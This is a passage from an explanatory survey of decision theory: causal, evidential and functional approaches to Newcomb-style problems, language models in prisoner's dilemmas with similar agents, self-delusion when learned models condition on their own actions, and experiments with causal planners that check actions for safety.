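One of Joyce's updating rules raises the agent's probability of shooting from 24% to about 25% in the first round. If the lesion stays as strongly linked to each choice as it was at the start, its probability rises to about 21% and the value of shooting falls to 1.7. The process stops when she has a 32% chance of shooting and a 25% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 10 − 40 × 0.25 = 0, the same as not shooting, so Joyce concludes that she may do either.

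Many people think she may not shoot at all. Joyce suspects that they are wary of departing from the status quo, and suggests a version where the despot will murder ten innocent people if she doesn't shoot. Some people then become less comfortable with doing nothing, even though the only change is that every payoff is 10 lower. Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* examines how an appeal to risk aversion fits with this kind of deliberation.

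Egan says nearly everyone would refuse to press the button that kills all psychopaths, and caution explains this refusal less convincingly. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also defends the causal verdict by appealing to what causal theorists already accept in Newcomb problems. Both replies would persuade only someone who is content to take both boxes.

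Joyce also accepts that the person deciding whether to shoot will regret either choice. Once she decides to shoot, she will think that she probably has the lesion and should have held back, and once she decides to hold back, she will think that she would probably have hit. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best supposing the planner has settled on it. Neither action is ratifiable here, but Joyce holds that a rational person can choose an action that isn't.

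### Trouble at the point of balance

At the point of balance in Death in Damascus, the planner thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving in either city. But Death is right 99% of the time, so planners like it survive 1% of the time. *Death in Damascus*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes an objection Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce that shows how to exploit this. When the planner chooses a city, it can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if it survives. It buys the ticket because it expects a return of $5.50, but the average return is 11 cents.

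Arif Ahmed proposed a related case in which the planner can pay to choose the city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Tossing the coin would raise the planner's real chance of survival from 1% to 50%, but a planner that already values each city at 0.5 won't pay anything for it. *Dicing with death* objects that the usual version of this argument ignores the effect of the planner's leanings, yet finds that deliberation still seems to end with the planner undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

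Indecision can itself be harmful. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts which city you will choose with only 60% accuracy, but that Death's sister will kill you at once if you end up unsure what to do. Picking a city and sticking to it gives you a 40% chance of survival, so that seems better, even though neither city is ratifiable. Schwarz wants decision theory to supply instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions must also cover cases with no ratifiable option.

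The instability may be hard to remove without giving up an attractive principle. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* traces it to a principle that standard causal decision theory satisfies, which concerns claims whose truth a choice can't affect. If two actions are equally rational supposing that such a claim is false, then how they compare overall should depend only on how they compare supposing that it is true.

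### Changing the action, the policy or the decision rule

All these calculations change the planner's action and leave everything else about it alone. A designer could instead change something further back:

- **The action** is what this machine does now. Changing it has no effect on an earlier prediction or on a copy.
- **The policy** belongs to this machine alone. If the predictor examined it, changing it changes the prediction too, but another machine's policy stays as it was.
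- **The decision rule** is the computation that produces the policy, wherever that computation runs. Changing its output changes the prediction and every copy.

In one of Neal's examples, half of the participants take one box with probability 80%, and the other half with probability 20%. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and predicts each group's likelier choice is right 80% of the time. But a participant who knows her policy is to take one box with probability 80% can deduce that the opaque box is full. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the prediction, because the prediction depended on her policy, which she already knows.

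MacDermott and colleagues represent these differences with mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a mechanism variable for each of these, which determines how the original variable responds to its causes. The decision's mechanism is the planner's rule for deciding. Arrows run from this rule to the decision and to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction.

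Evidential decision theory conditions on the decision. This gives the planner information about its rule, and therefore about the prediction. Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule, so the prediction stays the same. Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule, and both the decision and the prediction follow from it. As formulas, these are:

evidential: expected utility given D = d and what the planner observes

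causal: expected utility given do(D = d) and what the planner observes

functional: expected utility given do(rule = r)

The last formula leaves out the planner's observations. This matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the planner to take just that box when it sees it full. An evidential or causal planner that sees the million takes both boxes, since its choice can no longer tell it anything about what they contain. But such planners rarely see the million, so they average $11,000. A planner that would leave the $1,000 behind when it sees a full box, and take it otherwise, averages $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it evaluates whole rules without conditioning on what the planner sees.

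The predictor in this version forecasts only how the planner would respond to a full box. If it had to forecast the actual choice, a planner could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the large one was full and one box when it was empty.

For the two copies, the result also depends on the kind of change the planner supposes. Both machines compiled their policies from the same source code. If the planner supposes a physical change to its own compiled policy, the other machine's policy stays the same. In functional decision theory, the planner instead supposes that the code itself yields a different policy, so the other machine's policy changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of change a logical intervention.

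| Theory | What it varies | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Action, by conditioning | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Action, by intervening | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateless causal | Policy, by physical intervention | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | Policy, by conditioning | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional | Decision rule, by logical intervention | One box | One box | Cooperate |

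### What would follow if the program had a different output?

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set out the theory under that name. Its causal graph includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, including the planner's own decision procedure. The planner applies Pearl's do-operator to the variable for that procedure and picks the output with the best results. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier described the reasoning for two machines running the same algorithm. Both machines will do whatever the algorithm selects, so each gets 2 if it selects "cooperate" and 1 if it selects "defect". It therefore selects "cooperate".

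In Death in Damascus, a functional planner supposes that its decision procedure outputs "Aleppo" and concludes that Death has probably predicted this. It reasons the same way about Damascus, so it gives itself a 1% chance of survival in either city. It would therefore refuse the $1 ticket, and would give up anything worth less than 0.49 to use Ahmed's coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and Soares, takes Ahmed's case to show that causal decision theory leaves out some of the ways the world depends on a choice. A forum post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, argues that Joyce's theory is already a partial version of functional decision theory, and that adding one intermediate step with no causal consequences would turn it into the full theory.

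The main objection is that nobody knows what else should change when the planner supposes, contrary to mathematics, that its program has a different output, a problem Soares and Fallenstein left open. An exact copy's output would presumably change too. It is much less clear what would happen to a version of the program rewritten in another language, a model trained further from the same weights, or a predictor that had only learned from the planner's past choices.

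An experiment can't show what would happen if the same program gave a different output, because changing the output means changing the program. MacDermott and colleagues describe how an outsider could, in principle, learn the effects of actions and policies by assigning them at random to similar agents. When assigning actions, the outsider must do so in a way that the predictor can't foresee. *Functional Decision Theory* says that learning from observation and experiment what depends on a program's output may be the theory's largest open problem.

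MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. It requires only ordinary conditional probabilities, which a planner could estimate by watching what happens to agents with different policies. The two theories seem to differ only in cases like the gene that causes both smoking and cancer, which some philosophers consider badly defined. However, these conditional probabilities bring back the problem with the server log. If agents with one policy also differ in other ways that the predictor can see, the planner can't tell from their record what would happen to an agent that switched policies.

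### How far does the rule affect the prediction?

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) treats the decision theory a person follows as an ordinary variable with causes and effects. A policymaker wants to know which theory to promote, for example through education, so that people do best on average. In Newcomb's problem, the theory determines the choice and may also affect the prediction. The predictor can also use traits such as age and schooling, which may influence the theory a person follows.

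Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Suppose that people's beliefs are accurate and that the predictor is reliable enough for evidential theorists to take one box. Causal theorists take both, so they always collect x. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" prediction would rise if the policymaker switched everyone from the evidential to the causal theory. The switch gains x and loses z × Δ on average, so causal decision theory does better when

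Δ < x ÷ z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

Δ depends on how the predictor makes its predictions as well as how accurate they are. A predictor might look only at people's schooling and be right 99% of the time because schooling currently correlates with how people choose. If the policymaker converts everyone to causal decision theory without changing their schooling, the predictions stay the same, so Δ is zero and everyone who used to take one box gains $1,000. If the predictor instead reads each planner's program and is still right 99% of the time after a switch, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Evidential planners then average $990,000 and causal planners $11,000.

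A causal theorist can accept all of this. Installing a rule before the prediction is an action, and the prediction is one of its effects. A designer who follows causal decision theory should therefore build a planner that takes one box if the predictor will examine the program. Causal theorists and their opponents still disagree about whether that planner chooses rationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind. Sjölander's test doesn't address this, because it scores rules, not single choices. Sjölander also notes that a rule that chooses randomly could do better than either theory.

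### Language models facing similar agents

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a one-round prisoner's dilemma, along with a score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, for how similar the other player was. Each model made every decision ten times. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

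Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at a score of 80%, but in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

In many of their written reasoning traces, the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, and cooperating alone 0. At a similarity of b, cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting 1, so a model that reasons this way should cooperate when b is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues found that the models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff and hardly ever by the joint payoff. This reasoning is close to evidential decision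 theory. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as outside its control, as a causal theorist would.

The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to real ones.

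Real scores didn't reliably lead to cooperation either. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often the models agreed on a set of very hard exam questions, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests were higher and led mostly to cooperation. Agreement on any of these tests doesn't obviously show whether two models will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, which an evidential planner would need to know.

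### Reinforcement learners facing a predictor

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a program on Newcomb's problem with a clear box worth 1 and an opaque box worth 10 or nothing. The program chose a probability p of taking one box. The predictor read this policy and, with accuracy α, predicted one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average payoff is therefore

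10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff increases with p, the probability of taking one box, when 10(2α − 1) is more than 1, or when the prediction accuracy α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy, the program took one box above that threshold and both below it. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box yields 9 on average, compared with 2 for always taking both.

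In general, the program chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over a set of hypotheses. The worst-case rule did not affect its choice in this test, because Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It took one box because it compared policies and its model let the prediction depend on the policy.

A learner that compares actions instead can go wrong in this setting. Aryal and colleagues cite James Bell and others, who showed in 2021 that reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies, which may not be the best ones. Suppose α is 1 and the learner currently takes one box 90% of the time. The predictor then fills the opaque box in 90% of rounds, whichever action the learner takes that round. Taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 10, so the learner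 takes both more often. The predictor fills the box less often in response, but taking both still pays 1 more than taking one. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 1 per round, when always taking one would have earned it 10.

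## What happens when a learned model treats its own actions as evidence?

A reinforcement learner finds out what its actions do by taking them, but many models learn from records of someone else's actions instead. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. An engineer can turn such a model into a planner by training it on an expert's actions and observations, then carrying out the action it predicts the expert would take next.

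A model goes wrong by treating its own actions as evidence when the expert it learned from knew something that the records leave out. The missing fact is a hidden common cause of the expert's actions and their results, like the fault in the server log, and the model learns to infer it from the actions. The inference is sound while the expert is acting. Once the model generates the actions itself, they no longer depend on the missing fact, but the model still draws the inference. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion.

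### The prize-or-frog game

Their simplest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Suppose the model watches the expert open box 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize in box 1 given expert opens box 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

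The model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right.

Now the model plays by itself, without knowing where the prize is. It thinks the expert would be equally likely to open either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice, the same calculation makes it certain of a prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at ½, and

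P(prize given do(open box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The mistake can lead to large losses. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, and a planner can give up 0.3 to look inside a box before choosing. Looking first is worth 0.7, while choosing blindly is worth 0. A planner that conditions on its own choice values a blind choice at 1, so it never looks.

More records of the same kind won't help, because they would look the same if a host always put the prize in whichever box the player had just picked. In that case, choosing a box really would secure the prize. Ortega and colleagues stress that the model therefore needs to know the causal order as well as the probabilities.

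### Five arms and a noisy expert

When a model acts repeatedly, each action can strengthen the delusion. Ortega and colleagues show this with a multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. One of the five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert knows the best arm but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model imitates this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best.

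If the expert pulls arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, go up by a factor of 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1). A reward from arm 3 multiplies the odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3. A model that conditions on its own pulls applies the factor of 6 to those too:

| Result of the model's pull of arm 3 | Change in odds if it conditions | Change in odds if it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
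| Reward | × 18 | × 3 |
| No reward | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

So when the model conditions, even a failure doubles the odds in favour of the arm that failed.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. The payouts alone favour arm 1 over arm 3 by about 20,000 to 1, but conditioning on the pulls as well favours arm 3 by about 31 billion to 1. In all three intervention runs, the model tried several arms at first and then pulled arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds.

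In the printed conditioning runs, the model sticks to one arm more than the stated probabilities imply. Even a model that was certain which arm the expert favors should pull it only 60% of the time, because it should also copy the expert's lapses. But the direction of the error follows from the arithmetic in the table.

The intervening model's behaviour is called Thompson sampling. The model randomly picks a hypothesis about which arm is best, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability, and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. It explores because it is uncertain, and explores less as the rewards accumulate.

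### Traders and testimony

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a trading version of the game. An expert trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. In the records, every purchase and every sale is followed by a profit, but the trader's information is missing. A model that learns from these records to imitate the trader will predict a profit from every trade, but if rises and falls are equally likely, it will profit only half the time.

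Language models learn from text written by people who usually knew more than they wrote down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has not learned who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, and the model may treat it as if someone who knew the answer had written it.

For example, suppose the model gives Maxwell a 30% chance of being a paper's author and picks a name at random according to its probabilities. If it writes "Maxwell", that adds no evidence about who wrote the paper, so the chance should still be 30%. But if people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time, a model that treats its own sentence as if a person had written it will continue as though the chance were 95%.

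Ortega and colleagues propose treating the user's words as observations and the model's own words as interventions. The model should still take account of what it has said, but it should not infer from its own words what a human writer must have known. They add that the distinction makes little difference when the rest of the text is informative. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, for instance, the model has little need to guess.

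### Two error signals

Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a model to make this distinction. The expert has to be available during training:

1. Choose a hidden state at random, such as the location of the prize, and reveal it only to the expert.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then draws its own action from those probabilities.
3. The model's action goes into the history, and the environment responds to it.
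4. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and the model's error is −log of the probability it gave to that action.
5. The model also predicts the environment's response, and its error is −log of the probability it gave to what happened.

The error in step 5 is factual because it concerns something that happened, while the error in step 4 is counterfactual because it concerns what the expert would have done in the model's place. Training penalises the model for giving too little probability to the expert's action, not for the action the model sampled.

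In the prize-or-frog game, the model would find a frog half the time during training and learn to predict a prize with probability ½. If the game had a second turn, the expert would also teach the model to try the other box after finding a frog. Records of the expert alone contain no frogs, so a model trained only on them can't learn this.

An engineer also can't simulate the training from those records. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what would have followed the model's action. Another record may begin with that action, but the hidden state may have been different in that case. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes methods for a fixed hidden state as needing an expert to consult, a simulator, or both.

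Douglas and colleagues show that a model can learn from the results of its own actions, so an expert isn't always necessary. They trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, but the last five changed, and only the experts knew them. They then trained the model further on its own attempts, labelling each one that hadn't found the code as a failure. The gap between the model's predictions of success and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its accuracy barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mostly corrected its expectations.

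### Learning to search from an expert who never searches

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea as counterfactual teaching to robots and navigation. The student acts without the hidden information that the expert has. The expert then demonstrates what to do, and the student learns to predict the demonstration from its own history of attempts.

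In the running example, one of three doors is correct. A student that only copies the expert's records picks a door at random each time, so it has a 19 in 27 chance (70%) of finding the right one within three attempts. With the new method, in training cases where the student has failed at door A, the expert goes to B in some and C in others, so the student learns to try one of those. If the student has failed at both A and B, the expert always goes to C. The student therefore always finds the correct door by the third attempt, although the expert never searched.

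Poddar and colleagues tested the method in 11 environments. In one, a real robot had to pick up a cube with its cameras off. Over ten trials, its success rate was 40% higher than with plain copying.

Poddar and colleagues also compared a trained student with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote short programs to control a simulated robot. The robot had to use a camera on its wrist to find a peg, then insert the peg in a hole. The student succeeded about 78% of the time and Claude about 50%. The researchers conclude that frontier models still lack the ability to explore in this way. But when nothing was hidden, Claude succeeded only about 65% of the time, against about 90% for the expert that taught the student. Hiding the information therefore lowered Claude's success rate by about 15 percentage points, while the student was about 12 points below its expert. Most of the gap between Claude and the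 student seems to come from handling the peg, not from searching for it.

The method doesn't teach the student to look for information the expert already has, which is a limitation for planners. If a note on the wall showed which door was correct, an expert who knew the answer would never read it, so the student wouldn't learn to read it either.

Language-model training has a similar problem. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that can see a reference solution supplies the target for each next word. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined cases where a small model had gone wrong partway through an answer. The copy recovered a correct answer in 77% of them, and the model itself in 37%. But the model can't see the reference, so at best it learns the average of what the copy would write across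 the references that might apply.

In the bandit, that average leads to sensible exploration. In a mathematical argument, the student may need to check a step or abandon an approach, and a teacher that knows the answer has little reason to demonstrate either. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, notes that such a teacher "stops hesitating". It cites results in which the extra information caused a relative drop of up to 17% in the performance of thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

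### What language models do with their own output

A language model's past mistakes can also lead to new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with answers of which a chosen proportion were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

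The models were less accurate on turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better but were no better at handling errors in them. Thinking versions of the Qwen3 models were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text, and the history didn't include their earlier reasoning.

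This is related to self-delusion but not quite the same. The wrong answers contain no information about the dictionary, which the model can still see, but they do suggest that the writer is careless. A model that predicts text will continue a careless writer's work with more mistakes. The effect depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter stayed accurate where Sinha and colleagues' running total had failed, because the model only had to add 1 each time.

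*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found behaviour closer to the bandit runs. The model Gemma2 27B reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it still took the greedy action, the one that had looked best so far, in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. Reinforcement learning on self-generated reasoning made smaller Gemma2 models explore more and reduced, but did not eliminate, their tendency to repeat whichever action was most frequent in the history. These results don't show whether the repetition comes from treating past actions as evidence or from a simpler habit of copying.

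A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them apart from words written by others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports signs that models can do this after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Five post-trained models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own answers. A version of Llama 3.1 70B without post-training showed almost no difference.

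A model that recognises its own words may still treat them as testimony. Greater confidence could even make it less likely to abandon a false guess. Asvin G. and Lindsey used older models and simple prompts, so their results may not apply to agents whose histories mix their own words with files and tool outputs.

### Universal imitation

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a general theory of agents on the rule that actions are interventions, not evidence. The agent's hypotheses are computer programs, each of which generates both actions and the world's responses. Shorter programs start with more weight. After each exchange, the agent reweights the programs by how well they predicted the world's response and ignores how well they predicted its own action. It then acts by Thompson sampling over the programs.

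The rule against counting an agent's own actions as evidence matters when two programs predict the same responses but recommend different actions. The responses then favour neither program. If the agent did count its actions, whichever program it happened to follow first would gain weight, and the agent would become more likely to follow it again.

Other people's actions do count as evidence, because they reach the agent as observations. Ortega imagines a stream of examples with gaps in it. At each gap, a coin toss decides whether the world fills in the answer or the agent has to. The agent's target is whatever the world would have written. If there is always a single right answer,

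expected number of mistakes ≤ r × (−ln w)

where w is the starting weight of the program that describes the world, and r is an upper limit on the odds that the agent has to fill a gap. For a program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a fair coin, the agent should make at most 69 mistakes on average, however long it runs. If it has to fill nine gaps in ten, the limit is 624.

The agent can learn any computable pattern of behaviour this way, including reward maximisation, without a built-in reward. But the theory averages over infinitely many programs and assumes that the agent can sample from them, so it is not a practical design.

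The coin toss is also a strong assumption, because it requires that the agent can't tell beforehand whether it will have to fill the gap. If it can tell, what it learned from watching others may not apply when its own turn comes. In a chat, for example, special markers show the model when it is its turn to write.

### When a past action is real evidence

A model can learn from its own actions despite the risk of self-delusion. The deluded model mistakenly uses the expert's probabilities for its own action, like a planner that applies the operators' 29.2% to its own restarts. In the prize-or-frog game, if the model conditioned on a record of its own attempts, it would get the same answer as by intervening, which is why training on those attempts can help.

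A planner's past action is evidence if it depended on something the planner can no longer see. Suppose a planner detects an alarm and restarts a server. Its software later deletes the alarm reading but keeps the restart command in the planner's history. Since the planner restarts servers only when the alarm sounds, it should infer from the command that the server had a 69% chance of being faulty. If it treated the command as an intervention, it would return to its earlier estimate of 20% and lose what it had learned. If the software had kept the alarm reading, the command would add no information. Ortega's rule, which treats actions as interventions, is therefore safe for an agent with a complete history but can discard information when the history has gaps.

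The same applies to the guess about Maxwell. The model may have seen the author's name in training. If a later step can't recover how confident the model was when it wrote "Maxwell", the name is some evidence, but only as much as the model's track record on such guesses supports.

Past actions can also be evidence about the planner's policy. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that an assistant model asked to think of a food tended to settle on one before writing its first word. Its opening words are therefore a good guide to what it will write next.

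Here too, the model can go wrong by using someone else's record. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that learns from these players and imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond just one time in three. But it always follows a first diamond with two more, so it would win every game that it started with a diamond.

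The model's first diamond is good evidence about its own later moves, but the model's prediction comes from players who moved at random. If it retrains on its own winning games, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues saw a similar improvement in noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model imitating winners from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½.

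## Do planners with causal models choose better in experiments?

A planner that treats its actions as interventions can still choose badly if its model predicts their effects poorly. Experiments should therefore test both whether a causal model predicts better even when the evidential and interventional readings agree, and whether it helps the planner avoid bad choices when they differ.

### Random actions in synthetic worlds

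Madapathi tested the first in seven synthetic environments, five with 10 variables and two with 20. In each, a variable's next value depends on noise and the current values of its direct causes in a random causal graph. The training records cover 10,000 steps, and at about half of them Madapathi set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. Nothing hidden influenced these choices, so the two readings agree.

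Madapathi compared four kinds of forward model over 408 training runs. One was a causal model, which has a separate small neural network for each variable and learns which other variables feed into it. When an action sets a variable, the set value replaces the output of that variable's network. The other three were an autoencoder, a recurrent network and a small Transformer, which each treat the action as one more input to a single large network.

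The planner, which rejects actions it predicts will have unsafe results, then faced 300 decisions per environment, with six possible actions each time. An action was unsafe if it pushed a safety variable past a threshold within three steps. That variable was always the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the model had to trace effects through the graph. In a quarter of the decisions no action was safe, and the planner should have deferred.

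Some environments are harder than others, so Madapathi rescaled the rate of safety violations:

score = (planner's rate − oracle's rate) ÷ (no-model rate − oracle's rate)

The oracle simulates the true equations, and the no-model planner assumes that actions change nothing. A planner scores 0 if it does as well as the oracle and 1 if it does no better than the no-model planner. In one environment, the oracle chose an unsafe action 3.7% of the time, the no-model planner 37.7% and the causal planner 7.6%, which gives the causal planner a score of (7.6 − 3.7) ÷ (37.7 − 3.7), or about 0.11.

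| Forward model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set at once | 20 variables, one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, on the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best of the alternatives | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal, on learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the best evidence for causal structure. No model was trained on cases with two variables set at once, and the causal planner was safer than each alternative in at least 13 of 15 paired runs. The first column provides little evidence, since the causal planner beat the best alternative in only 8 of 15 pairs. The lead of 0.11 in the third column is also weak evidence, because its standard error is 0.12. The causal model's predictions were more accurate in all 396 paired comparisons, but better predictions didn't always change which action the planner picked.

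Much of the alternatives' poor performance came from how they handled actions. Madapathi corrected this from outside the models by having each one predict the next state with no action, overwriting the variables that the action sets, and continuing the simulation from there. On the 10-variable graphs, this improved the recurrent network's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and the Transformer's from 0.45 to 0.36. The best alternatives in the table all include the correction. An engineer who knows which variables an action sets can therefore get part of the benefit of a causal model without learning a causal graph.

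The bottom row of the table is for a causal model that has to construct its own variables. When the planner tries to set the third observed variable, this model sets its third latent variable, which may stand for something else. Correcting the action from outside cut the model's score from 0.68 to 0.34.

A model can also score well without a sparse graph. The best result for single-variable actions on the 10-variable graphs was 0.20, from a latent model that kept every possible connection. Its training data included what would have happened under a different action with the same noise, which only a simulator can supply. Even a model with the true graph scored 0.24 on the 10-variable graphs and 0.34 on the larger ones, so most of the remaining distance from the oracle comes from estimating the equations and starting from noisy observations.

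### A 36-fold improvement that disappeared

In an earlier version of the paper, Madapathi claimed that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, from 18% to 0.5%. Madapathi has withdrawn the claim for two reasons.

First, the model had learned a graph with no arrows. The true graph had 8, so the distance between the two graphs was 8, which the paper had reported as a sign of precise learning.

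The second is that the task didn't require causal reasoning. Each action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model only had to know that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2. The unsafe values ran from 1.6 to 2.5, but the training values stopped at 1.5, and the Transformer extrapolated badly. When Madapathi reran the task with unsafe values inside the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

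The new experiments avoid both problems, but their design still gives the causal model an advantage. The environments have the same form as the model's equations, and the planner knows exactly which variable each action sets.

### Comparing actions in the same situation

Madapathi's planner predicts the result of each action separately, whereas WhatIf, a robot system by Yang and colleagues, compares actions under the same physical conditions. WhatIf infers properties such as mass and friction from what the robot has seen, samples one possible set of conditions, and simulates every candidate action under those conditions. Each action has its own causal graph because a push and a grasp create different contacts.

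A heavy block makes most pushes go worse, so if the planner tests one push on a simulated heavy block and another on a light one, it may mistake the difference in blocks for a difference in pushes. Testing both pushes on the same block avoids this. When two plans have equally variable results with correlation ρ, testing them under shared conditions multiplies the number of simulations needed by 1 − ρ, so at a correlation of 0.9 the planner needs a tenth as many.

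WhatIf keeps its current plan unless another plan has a higher expected return and only a small probability of doing worse under the same conditions. Records can't determine that probability, just as they can't show whether restarts cause some outages while preventing others. The limit on harm is therefore only as reliable as WhatIf's assumptions about how mass and friction determine the result.

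After a failure, WhatIf infers the conditions the robot faced and searches for a plan that would have done better. If it finds one, the robot starts its next attempt from that plan, keeping the inferred mass and friction but not the momentary disturbances. If it finds none, the failure was probably unavoidable.

We don't yet know whether any of this improves a robot's choices, because Yang and colleagues describe their experiments but report no results. They plan to copy a simulator's state, run different actions from it with the same random seed, and compare the outcomes with WhatIf's predictions. In one condition, they will train the system on records that omit information the operator had, as in the server log. WhatIf assumes that the operator had no such information, so this condition would show how badly it fails when that assumption is false.

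### Checking an action before it runs

Another approach is to have the planner check whether it can know an action's effect at all. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes a program that does this for language agents, which are language models that use software tools. When the agent proposes an action, CIVeX takes a causal graph supplied by the designers and a log of past cases, and works as follows:

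1. It checks whether back-door or front-door adjustment can recover the action's effect from the log.
2. If so, it estimates the effect and a one-sided 95% lower bound. It executes the action if the bound is at least zero and the cost is acceptable, and otherwise rejects it.
3. If the log can't settle the effect, it asks for an experiment, provided that the action is cheap and reversible.
4. Otherwise it abstains.

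In Rovai's example, an agent proposes to add an index to a database table. The graph lists query volume and write volume as the only common causes of adding an index and of faster queries, and the log records both. The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds with a lower bound of 2.85, so CIVeX executes the action. If the graph also had a hidden common cause, CIVeX would request an experiment. It would also request one in the server log example, since a restart takes little effort and the graph marks the fault as hidden.

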